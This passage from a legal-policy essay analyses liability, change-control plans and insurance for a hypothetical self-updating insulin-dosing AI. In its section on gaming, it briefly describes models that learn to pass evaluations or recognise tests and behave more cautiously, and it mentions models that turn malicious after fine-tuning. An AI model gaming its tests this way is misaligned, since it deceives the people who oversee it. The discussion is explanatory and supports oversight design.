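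Makers of AI systems that change their own weights have mostly lost the defence that a defect arose after release. Article 11 still allows that defence, unless the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms by name, and "control" includes the ability to supply updates. A company would therefore stay liable even if each device adjusted its own weights and reported nothing back, as long as the company could still send it a patch. To use the defence, the company would have to give up the ability to correct the device, which a court might also treat as a defect.

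The poisoning attack on the weekly data would not excuse the company either, though it might have under a contract. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and an outsider's act together cause the damage, so the patient would only need to show that a controller this vulnerable to false readings was defective. No contract term or national cap can limit what she recovers.

### A different clock for the defence

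Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but changes when the state of knowledge is assessed. Under the 1985 directive, what counted was the knowledge available when the product went into circulation, which for the controller means January. The new text adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A company might read "or" as letting it choose January, but the relevant recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests it cannot. If it cannot, the company has to show that nobody could have discovered the fault at any time up to September, by which point there had been 35 earlier updates and eight months of readings.

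Read literally, the new wording means that a testing method published in November could defeat the defence for an injury in September, because the period of control does not end with the accident. Although the text does not require it, judges will probably consider only research available at the time of the injury, since nobody can use research that does not exist yet.

If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the modified product as reaching the market when the change happens. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in product-safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard or change or increase an existing one.

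Suppose each weekly update raises the bedtime dose for evening exercisers by 1%. No single update looks substantial, but 36 of them compound to a 43% increase (1.01^36 ≈ 1.43). Because the definition compares the product with its original performance, a court ought to consider the full 43%. A maker that planned for such changes, or had them approved beforehand, has a better chance of staying below the threshold.

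If update 36 does cross that threshold, the ten-year limit on claims starts again in September. The same rule might bring older devices under the new law. A controller sold in January 2026 falls under the 1985 regime, but if learning has made it a different product by spring 2027, a patient could argue that the new product reached the market then. No court has decided this, and the company would argue that it placed the device on the market only once.

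### Help with proof

The patient has no access to the weights, the reward or the test results, but the new directive makes it easier for her to prove her case. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an understandable form. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company refuses, if an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, which can include a rule that the device keep logs. The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, like the one that injured the French shop assistant, and an overnight low is less obvious than that.

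Her best route is probably the presumption for complex cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that the device was *likely* to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of her injury. The recitals give machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, and a claimant can show that the AI is hard to explain without explaining how it works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

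The disclosure rule is less useful for a system with 36 versions because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes weights that the company deleted in June. Unless the law required the company to keep them, the patient would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, which requires her to show more.

None of this touches the development-risk defence itself. The company had to prove that from the start, and missing records can only hurt it.

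### Where the EU's member states stand

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some will almost certainly be late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve others had drafts. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that parliament still had no government bill.

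If a member state is late in transposing the directive, a patient there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. She has to sue under the old national law, which judges will interpret in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows.

States may also drop the development-risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025; updated by the law firm Covington in August 2026) lists nine that are keeping it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland's draft, like its existing law, has no such defence. Hungary limits the defence for medicines that patients used as instructed, and Germany denies it to makers of genetically engineered products.

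A state that has had the defence until now may remove it only for specific categories of product. It has to justify the exclusion by a public interest, notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. Medical devices that change their weights after release would be a plausible category, but none of the exclusions that the two law firms describe is for such devices.

### The American version

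American product liability is also called strict liability, but in most states the definition of a defect depends partly on which risks were foreseeable. Section 2 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability (1998) defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, for which the maker is liable however careful it was. A design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and a missing warning is a defect only if a reasonable warning would have reduced them. The commentary holds sellers responsible for knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

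The patient would therefore like to call update 36 a manufacturing defect. She could argue that the company intended a device that keeps patients within safe limits and that the September weights departed from that intention. The company would answer that all 10,000 devices had identical weights and behaved as the reward had trained them to, so the defect was one of design. The company probably has the stronger argument. Burton's approach in the blood case also points to a design defect, since he compared an infected bag with clean ones from the same producer, and in September there was no unaffected controller to compare.

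New Jersey's highest court has ruled both ways on whether manufacturers are liable for dangers that nobody could have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers had developed diseases from asbestos. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger at the time, but the court did not allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier. It added that what an industry knows depends on how much it spends on research.

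Two years later the court retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a woman whose teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic when she was small. The court held that a drug maker need only warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about, and confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not available, as in Europe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court disagreed in 2001, holding in a case about latex gloves that a strict liability claim does not require the risk to be foreseeable. The state's legislature restored that requirement ten years later.

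The rule in *Beshada* did not prevail, but the court's point about research spending was right, and it applies especially to AI. Outside scientists could study asbestos workers, but only the company can inspect the controller's weekly weights. What anyone could have discovered about update 36 therefore depends almost entirely on what the company chose to measure.

American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. This liability requires no defect, but under section 20 of the Restatement's volume on physical harm, the activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil would apply this rule to training and releasing advanced AI systems whose abilities their makers cannot predict. The dosing controller fits poorly, because a cap on the dose would remove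 most of the danger. Oddly, the test also excludes any activity whose danger nobody suspects, however dangerous it turns out to be.

Legislators have started to address AI directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. California's law is narrower. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which rules out Karnow's superseding cause, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

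In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims against medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. If the controller had passed that review, the patient's claim might be blocked before a court considered whether the controller was defective.

### Who should bear harm that nobody could discover?

Since 1985, most European states have left victims to bear the loss from undiscoverable harm. AI has revived the argument over this. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left when the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal, which would have made fault-based claims easier. A week later, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the centrist groups in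 the European Parliament had split over bringing such rules back.

The simplest argument for making the producer pay is that the producer can spread the loss. A $5 million injury is $500 for each of the controller's 10,000 users, which the producer could add to the price. If the patient had to bear it, the loss would ruin one household. The producer also earns money from the updates, and the patient did not in any real sense choose to be part of the experiment.

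A company can spread only so much liability across its users through prices. If one update injured 200 patients, the bill would be $1 billion, or $100,000 per user, which is too much to recover that way. The company would go bankrupt, and the victims' legal right to compensation would do them no good. This is one reason proposals for strict liability often include compulsory insurance.

The defence also weakens a company's incentive to update its model less often. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule gives a careful company no reason to do less of something dangerous. Suppose that weekly learning earns a company $1 million a year more than a frozen model would, and that undiscoverable faults injure patients at a cost of $25,000 per update, or $1.3 million a year. If the defence covers those injuries, the company keeps updating, although patients lose more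 than it gains. Without the defence, it would freeze the weights or update less often. Esper and Keating are right that no precaution can guard against the unforeseeable, but a company that cannot foresee a particular fault can still decide how often to risk one. However, the $1 million includes patients' gains from better dosing only to the extent that they pay for them, so strict liability could also stop some updates that do more good than harm.

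In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies recommended that producers be strictly liable for defects that appear after release, for as long as they control the updates, without a development-risk defence. It reasoned that producers should not be able to use the defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. Anyone who sells a system that learns from use can predict this. In 2024 the EU's legislators adopted the liability for defects that appear after release but kept the defence.

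In *Liability for AI* (2021), the German law professor Herbert Zech argues that liability rules exist mainly to make people manage risks, so liability should fall on whoever can control them. Strict liability suits that purpose where a producer or operator knows far more than any judge could about which risks are worth running. Where nobody clearly has control any more, Zech suggests that social insurance might take over. The dosing controller is an easy case on this view, because one company writes the reward, sets the schedule and runs the tests. Alef has many small programs from many makers, so it is the kind of system for which his approach would need social insurance.

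The main evidence on the producers' side is a 2004 study for the Commission by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute. It concluded that the defence balances innovation and consumer protection. It also concluded that without the defence, companies in high-technology and high-risk sectors would find it very difficult to buy reasonable insurance for their development risks, money would move from research to premiums, and consumers would eventually be harmed by the lost innovation.

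The 2004 study's forecast that insurers would withdraw without the defence deserves some scepticism. Finland and Luxembourg have done without it since they adopted the 1985 directive, and Finland is choosing to continue without it, which would be strange if insurers had left. But both markets are small, and insurers can offset a Finnish loss with premiums from elsewhere, which would not work if the whole continent dropped the defence. The study's concern about insurance is also stronger for a learning system than for the drugs and chemicals that people had in mind then, because the insurer would have to cover faults in software that does not exist when it signs the policy.

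But the defence leaves the loss with the patient, her family and whoever pays for her care, none of whom can inspect an update or refuse it. If an insurer with access to the company's records cannot price the risk, the patient cannot either. The better argument for the defence is that some useful products would not exist without it, but that argument is weak for the controller, because its maker could already sell a frozen version. The directive does at least require the Commission's first review, due by December 2030, to report on whether product liability insurance is still available.

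### The defence applied to update 36

If the company could have found the fault by replaying evening-exercise nights through the new weights, the defence fails quickly. Doctors already knew that exercise makes insulin act more strongly, and simulation was an established method. It does not matter whether other makers used it or whether this company thought of it. Cost does not matter either, at least on the European Court's reading. A fault that only a $2 million trial would have revealed still counts as discoverable, so the company is liable even if a negligence court would excuse it for skipping the trial.

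The period of control makes this easier to prove. The fleet reports about 1,400 nights a week with evening exercise and high bedtime glucose. If by August the rising doses had caused an alarming low on only one in a hundred of those nights, the company would have received 14 such readings a week, each with the time and dose. It could hardly argue that science was unable to discover the defect when those readings were on its own servers.

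Now suppose the company did everything a careful maker would do. It penalised lows, tested evening exercisers, watched the fleet's readings and found nothing. Update 36 overdoses a patient only when 20 different readings fall into one particular combination. Nobody could have found this fault by testing. If each reading has ten levels, there are 10^20 combinations, and a test rig trying a million per second would need about three million years to get through them.

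Whether the defence succeeds depends on how the court defines the defect. If the defect is the failure on this particular combination of readings, nobody knew of it and the company escapes liability. If it is the tendency of weekly learning to produce an occasional dangerous dose, the defect was known, and the company is in the position of the blood authorities, who knew that some bags were infected but could not tell which. Courts face a similar choice in negligence between broad and narrow descriptions of harm. Burton's judgment and the expert group's reasoning both favour the broad description.

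A serious objection to going that far is that "some update will go wrong somehow" is true of all software. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no software maker could ever use it. The EU's legislators presumably did not intend that, since they brought software into the directive and kept the defence in the same text. Doctors in the blood case knew about a specific danger, an infection that came from donors and attacked the liver. A court could reasonably draw the line at a danger that engineers have described and seen happen, such as a reward that favours overdosing, and leave the company its defence for a mechanism that no one had reported.

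The patient can avoid this question with a simpler argument, that the defect was the missing cap on the bedtime dose. A controller that learns every week and has no fixed upper limit is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whichever combination of readings eventually exposes the defect. Anyone could have seen in January that the cap was missing, so the company cannot claim that the defect was undiscoverable.

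The remaining case is one in which the company had capped the dose where every specialist agreed it should, and the learned dose stayed below the cap. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 patients have a metabolic condition that no doctor has yet described. The January doses happened to be low enough for them, but update 36 gives them a dose that causes seizures, though it is safe for everyone else. The company would have a real chance of succeeding with the defence in Germany or the Netherlands, and none in Finland if its draft becomes law. The first reported seizures would make the danger known, so a patient hurt by the same weights a month later could defeat the defence. But the update reaches all 30 on the same night, and those injured before anyone reports a seizure would go without compensation.

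## Fixing in advance how a system may change

The company could have avoided much of the argument over update 36 by deciding in January how far the weekly updates could move a patient's dose. A change plan records such decisions. It states which changes a system may make and how its maker will test each one, and a regulator or other outside body approves it beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves change plans for medical devices. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has a similar rule that will not apply to medical devices until 2028. Both address the problem that a safety test covers only the version tested.

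### Why a safety test goes out of date

An evaluation report on a frozen model stays accurate for as long as people use that model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this fails for a model that keeps learning. If evaluators test a model, M, and it then learns from its users, those users soon have M′, then M″, and the report describes a model they no longer use.

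The Initiative's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users push back on its refusals, and many of them are security professionals or annoyed developers with honest reasons. If the updates reward satisfied users, CodeBot learns over thousands of conversations to refuse less and less, even though nobody attacked it or chose the change. In a real case, Cursor's model learned to ask too many questions in much the same way.

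How quickly a test goes out of date depends on the kind of update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on AI agents that keep learning, distinguishes bounded from unbounded updates and legible from inscrutable ones. Updates are unbounded if the system can drift any distance from the version its developers tested, and legible if a person can read what changed. Both properties come in degrees. An assistant that learns by adding lines to a text file has legible updates, because anyone can open the file, read the lines and delete a bad one.

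The dosing controller's updates have no limits, and nobody can interpret them. A hard cap on the dose would limit what the updates can do to a patient, but it wouldn't make the weights any easier to interpret. Change plans mostly work this way, by limiting what a system can do without making it easier to understand.

### The FDA's change plans

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker usually has to apply again to make an important change, which is impractical for a product that changes every week. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a change plan together with the device, so that changes within the plan need no new application. Makers can use a plan on any of the agency's three main review routes, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA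 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance describes the three parts of a plan. The "description of modifications" lists the specific changes the maker intends and the performance the changed device must reach. The "modification protocol" sets out, step by step, how the maker will manage its data, retrain and evaluate the model, and deliver the update. The maker must set the pass marks in advance, so it cannot lower them after a disappointing result. The "impact assessment" weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the testing limits the risks.

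The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that staff approve individually, so the controller's weekly loop could in principle qualify. The FDA urges makers of high-risk and life-sustaining devices to consult it early, and its reviewers would probably have asked about a reward with no penalty for lows.

The guidance is not binding, but breaking an approved plan has legal consequences. If a maker departs from the plan, for instance by releasing a version that missed its pass marks, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized. The 2022 law also limits drift from one generation of devices to the next. Makers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one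 later changed under the plan.

Few makers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Use may be rising, since the consultancy Innolitics counted plans for 30 of the 295 AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025, or about 10%. Neither count shows how many devices learn automatically, because a plan can also cover a model that staff retrain once a year.

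### The EU's rules and their dates

Under the AI Act, makers of "high-risk" AI systems must show before sale that the systems meet the Act's requirements. These systems include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. If a maker later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that keep learning, provided that the maker determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, points out that the learned changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, the exception would not cover an update that took a device's doses beyond the range its maker had assessed.

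Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it learns from later. Makers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs feeding back, or reduce it as far as possible. The dosing controller has a feedback loop. Once every device gives large bedtime doses after exercise, the company collects no readings that show how the same patients do on smaller ones. It could prevent this by leaving a few hundred devices on the January weights for comparison.

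Makers must also monitor their systems after sale, by collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lives. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed its power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

None of these duties binds the controller's maker yet. The amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products. The Commission had proposed taking medical devices largely out of the Act, but the Council and Parliament kept them in, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The EU may also adopt change plans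 more like the American ones. A proposed revision of its medical device law would let makers agree such plans with certification bodies, according to *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* in Solicitors Journal.

The Act may not apply to older devices at all. If the company sold its first controller before 2 August 2028, the Act applies only if the design changes significantly after that date. The company could argue that weekly learning is part of the design, so the design has not changed. If a court agreed, a system could be exempt even though its weights changed every week.

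### What each safeguard can catch

A change plan relies on a few engineering measures. The most familiar is a test before each release, which Cursor also uses. The test catches faults that are common enough to appear in it. If a fault causes harm on one night in 10,000, it has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 simulated nights.

A release test also covers one system at a time. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses AI to score each patient's surgical risk, and two other AI systems use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set ward alarm thresholds. The maker of the risk model updates it within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were never validated on the new scores, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody changed them.

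A limit on distance restricts how far a new version may move from the tested one. Engineers can easily measure how much the weights have changed or how much extra training the model has had, but neither measure predicts behaviour well. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique that bounds how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The models that turned malicious after a little training on insecure code support this view.

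The alternative is to compare both versions' outputs on the same inputs. This costs more, but it works well for a controller, whose output is a number. It is harder for a chatbot, because two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Each new version also has to be compared with the tested version, not just the previous one. If a plan allowed the dose to move 2% a week from the previous version, the dose could almost triple in a year (1.02^52 ≈ 2.8).

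Logs don't prevent harm by themselves, but they help an expert trace a harmful update and let the company notice a trend if somebody reads them. A log of 10,000 people's nightly glucose readings poses an obvious privacy risk. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises the same concern about continuous monitoring in general.

With a staged release, a small share of users get the new weights first. This would have contained a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers immediately, but it misses harm that is rare or slow. High average glucose, for example, takes years to damage the eyes, and no company will wait years between stages. Rollback, which restores an earlier version, shortens the harm once someone has noticed it. It works only if the company has kept the old weights, and it comes too late for anyone already injured.

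All these measures assume that the maker controls the updates. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent may not know how to test for this, and the developer, who does, has less control over how the tool changes. If each dosing controller learned separately, the company would have 10,000 versions a week to test instead of one.

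### A change plan for the dosing controller

Suppose the company had written this plan in January:

- Changes allowed: once a week, the company may change the shared weights, using readings from registered devices. The reward, the sensor and the range of patients stay the same.
- Testing: the company runs the new weights on 20,000 simulated nights that it never uses for training. Dangerous lows, meaning glucose below 54 milligrams per decilitre, may occur on at most 1% of all nights, and on at most 1% of nights among children, people over 65 and people with kidney disease. The average dose must stay within 5% of January's.
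- Release: 500 devices run the new weights for a week. If more than 1% of their nights include a dangerous low, the company restores the previous version. It keeps every version and every test result.
- Impact: the main risk is an overdose during sleep, which the limits on lows and the staged release reduce.

The plan does not test people who exercise at night as a separate group, though it otherwise looks reasonable. Suppose that dangerous glucose lows occurred on 0.5% of nights in January, and that by update 36 they occur on 5% of nights with both evening exercise and high bedtime glucose. Those nights make up 2% of all nights, and the dose on them is 43% higher than in January. Nothing else has changed, and people in the three tested groups exercise as often as everyone else.

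| Check | Limit | Update 36 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lows, all test nights | 1% | 0.59% | Pass |
| Dangerous lows, each tested group | 1% | about 0.59% | Pass |
| Change in average dose since January | 5% | 0.86% | Pass |
| Dangerous lows on the first 500 devices | 1% | about 0.59% | Pass |

Update 36 would have gone out to everyone, because the plan averages a large harm to a few patients with everyone else's safe nights. With the update, the 20,000 test nights would have produced about 118 dangerous lows, up from 100 in January but below the limit of 200. The company already had evidence of the harm, since about 20 of the roughly 400 test nights with exercise and high bedtime glucose would have ended in a dangerous low. A 1% limit for that group would have allowed only four.

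Rollback would also have helped little. The dose had risen by about 1% a week, so restoring update 35 would have lowered it by only 1%. The company would have had to realise that the fault was gradual and then go back many versions.

Adding exercisers to the list would have stopped update 36, but the next fault may affect a group that nobody has listed. A better fix is to store the January weights on every device alongside the learned ones and keep each dose within 15% of what the January weights would give for the same readings. This limit would have taken effect at update 15, in April, even if nobody had thought about exercise. It would also have contained the fault that appears only with one particular combination of 20 readings, because the device checks every dose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this design compartmentalisation, which separates a stable part that holds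 the safety behaviour from a part that learns. The limit would not protect a patient whom even 10% more insulin would harm.

### How a plan affects liability and insurance

A company that has written down a danger cannot later claim that the danger was unforeseen. If the plan mentions low blood sugar after exercise, the patient's lawyer will read that line to the jury. The same line would undermine a plea of force majeure, and it would probably defeat the development-risk defence, because it proves that the company knew about this type of defect. Leaving dangers out of the plan would gain the company little, since courts ask what a reasonable maker would have foreseen.

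A plan can also help the company, because keeping to a sensible one is good evidence of reasonable care. Breaking the plan, however, gives the patient evidence of a breach. Under the EU's strict liability, the company would pay for a defect whether or not it followed the plan. In the United States, it would argue that updates within an approved plan share the protection that *Riegel* gives to devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. That decision left room for claims that a maker had violated the FDA's requirements, so a company that departed from its plan would be much more exposed to liability.

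An insurer that signs a one-year policy in January has to judge about 50 versions of the controller that do not exist yet. With the 15% limit on every device, it can roughly estimate the worst of them by simulating the January version with doses 15% higher and 15% lower. It doesn't have to predict what the controller will learn, but it does have to check that the limit works and that nobody can remove it unnoticed. How much this lowers the premium depends on how insurers price a changing risk.

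### Cost, gaming and lost learning

A $10,000 replay every week costs $520,000 a year, or $52 per patient for a device with 10,000 patients. For a device with 500 patients, it would cost $1,040 each, which might end the product. Testing finer groups of patients also adds work. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, give 1,024 combinations, and testing each on 400 nights would take about 410,000 simulated nights, some 20 times as many as in the plan. The computer time would be cheap, but a simulator that is accurate for every combination would be expensive.

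Gaming is harder to prevent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if a model learns from its evaluations, it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safe. It may also learn to recognise questions that look like a test and answer those more cautiously. The dosing controller receives only readings and has no obvious way to tell a test from a real night, but its makers can still make a test unreliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an automatic process trains 20 unsafe candidates and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Makers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and replacing the test nights regularly. They can also game the approval by writing a plan so broad that almost any update falls within it. CERRE points out that makers have a strategic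 choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. If the plan is broad, the insurer has to assume a worse worst case.

The limits also block useful learning. If some patients need 30% more insulin than the January version gave them, a controller with a 15% limit can go only halfway, and their glucose will stay high until the company gets approval for a larger increase. That seems acceptable for a device that can kill a sleeping patient. The company could recover much of the benefit by running a full trial once a year and, with the regulator's approval, using the version that passes as the new reference point. Patients who needed the larger dose would wait up to a year for it.

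## What makes a risk insurable, and what insurers cover now

A court can order the company to pay the injured patient $5 million, but she will receive it only if the company has the money or an insurer pays on its behalf. An insurer decides whether to sell the company a policy based on the kind of risk, and the policy's wording determines whether the insurer has to pay.

### What an insurer sells

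An insurer charges a fixed premium and promises to pay if an uncertain loss occurs. It can afford to do this because many unrelated losses add up to a fairly steady total. Suppose 100 device makers each face an average of one $5 million claim a year, and no maker's claims affect another's. Each maker has about a 26% chance of two or more claims in a year, which might bankrupt it. An insurer covering all 100 would face between 80 and 120 claims in about 19 years out of 20.

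Some policies pay for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse or lost sales. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes other people, and usually its legal costs. Update 36 would cause both kinds of loss. The patient's compensation would be a liability, and any sales lost because the company had to withdraw the controllers would be its own loss.

A liability insurer pays damages only if the policyholder is liable, so a court's rulings on breach or the development-risk defence also determine what the insurer pays. The hospital's claim for rented pumps is harder to insure, because the company owes that money only under the lease. Standard American liability policies exclude most liability that a company takes on purely by contract, since a company could otherwise promise its customers anything at the insurer's expense.

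### Berliner's criteria

The usual test of whether private insurers can cover a risk comes from *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists its nine criteria. Five are actuarial: how random the losses are, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses happen, and how much more the policyholder knows than the insurer. The two market criteria are adequate premiums and acceptable limits on cover. The last two are consistency with public policy and legality.

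Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condensed Berliner's list into six conditions:

1. losses are random (the condition called fortuity);
2. the insurer can assess their probability and severity;
3. losses are independent of one another;
4. the largest possible loss has a limit;
5. both sides can accept the premium;
6. the loss does not come from an intentional act, or from carelessness that the insurance itself encourages (moral hazard).

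Fortuity needs separate treatment because it depends on what the company knew and courts have argued about it at length. The controller does well on some of the other five conditions and poorly on others.

An insurer can learn a good deal about ordinary lows, because 10,000 patients produce 70,000 nights of readings a week. Lasting injuries are much rarer. If one version of the weights caused one such injury per 100,000 patient-nights, it would have about an even chance of injuring nobody before the next version replaced it, so a dangerous version could produce no claims. Severity is easier to assess, since lawyers and insurers have valued brain injuries for decades. It is much harder to assess for generative AI. CSIS lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

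A single update can injure many patients at once, but all the resulting claims are against one policyholder and are independent of what happens to the insurer's other customers. Insurers worry much more about an outside model that thousands of their customers use. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford one AI provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues consider this risk of simultaneous losses the only truly new insurability problem that AI creates. The controller's maker mostly avoids it because it built its own model.

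Insurers make very large risks acceptable to themselves by capping what they will pay, but a cap does not reduce the loss to the people harmed. If an update injured 200 patients at $5 million each, a $50 million policy would fully compensate only ten of them, and the other 190 would have claims against a company that could not pay.

The premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's costs and a margin for uncertainty. In the earlier example, weekly learning earned the company $1 million a year more than a frozen model. If an insurer charged more than $1 million a year extra for the learning version, the company would do better to freeze the weights.

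Insurance creates moral hazard, because a company with cover has less reason to spend $10,000 a week on replaying simulated nights. The insurer can make the replay a condition of cover, but then it has to check that the company does it. Riskier companies may also be more likely to apply. A survey by the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, gives some evidence that firms which use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious AI incident, are the most eager to buy cover.

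The Geneva Association judged that generative AI violates three of Berliner's criteria, because the largest possible loss and the average loss are too big and insurers know too little. According to CSIS, the Association found five more criteria under strain and only one that AI met comfortably. Leung and colleagues, however, scored "model drift" as meeting all six of their conditions. The assessments differ partly because Leung and colleagues count a loss as bounded if the contract caps it, while the Geneva Association considered how large the loss itself could become. Counting only the capped loss suits an insurer deciding whether to sell a policy, but the Geneva Association's approach is a better guide for a patient.

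### Fortuity and expected injury

Fortuity is the requirement that an insured loss be accidental from the insured's point of view. Without it, a company could harm people deliberately and have its insurer pay for the damage. The standard American general liability policy therefore excludes injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

Negligence law makes the company liable for harm that a reasonable maker would have foreseen. If "expected" in the exclusion meant "foreseeable", the exclusion would therefore cancel almost all the cover the company had paid for. American courts avoid this by requiring a higher degree of expectation, though they disagree about how high.

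*City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979) concerned a city whose sewage pump repeatedly shut down, flooding people's basements. The federal appeals court held that harm is expected if the policyholder knew or should have known that it was substantially probable, which requires a higher likelihood than reasonable foreseeability does. The insurer had to pay for the first flood but not the later ones, because by then the city knew the cause and the likelihood of a repeat and had done too little about it.

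Ten years later another federal appeals court took a view more favorable to policyholders. *City of Johnstown v. Bankers Standard* (1989) concerned a landfill that had polluted groundwater, and the court held that taking even a calculated risk does not amount to expecting damage. Under this ruling, a policyholder loses cover only if it intended the harm or knew that its act would directly and inevitably cause it.

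A company with many customers can be nearly certain that it will eventually hurt somebody. If one update in 200 contains a fault that injures someone, then with weekly updates the chance of at least one such fault is 23% over a year and 93% over ten years. Carmakers are in the same position, and they still buy liability insurance. The Third Restatement counts near-certainty of harm as intent only when the harm would fall on a particular person or a small group in one place, so near-certainty that some customer somewhere will be hurt is not enough. By the same reasoning, a company should not lose its cover because its change plan lists overnight lows as a danger.

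### The window between foreseeable and expected

For liability insurance to pay, harm has to be foreseeable enough to make the company negligent, but not so expected that the insurer can refuse the claim. Most of the possible accounts of update 36 meet both conditions. If the company skipped the replay and had no idea that exercisers were at risk, it was careless, and liability insurance is meant to cover carelessness.

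The company gets closer to the upper edge as it learns more. By August, in the earlier example, its servers were receiving 14 alarming lows a week from patients who exercised in the evening. If nobody looked at these readings, a court following *Johnstown* would treat the injury as an accident, while a court following *Carter Lake* might ask whether the company should have known that injuries were substantially probable. If a manager had read the figures, understood the cause and let the updates continue, the company would be in much the same position as the city in *Carter Lake* after the first flood.

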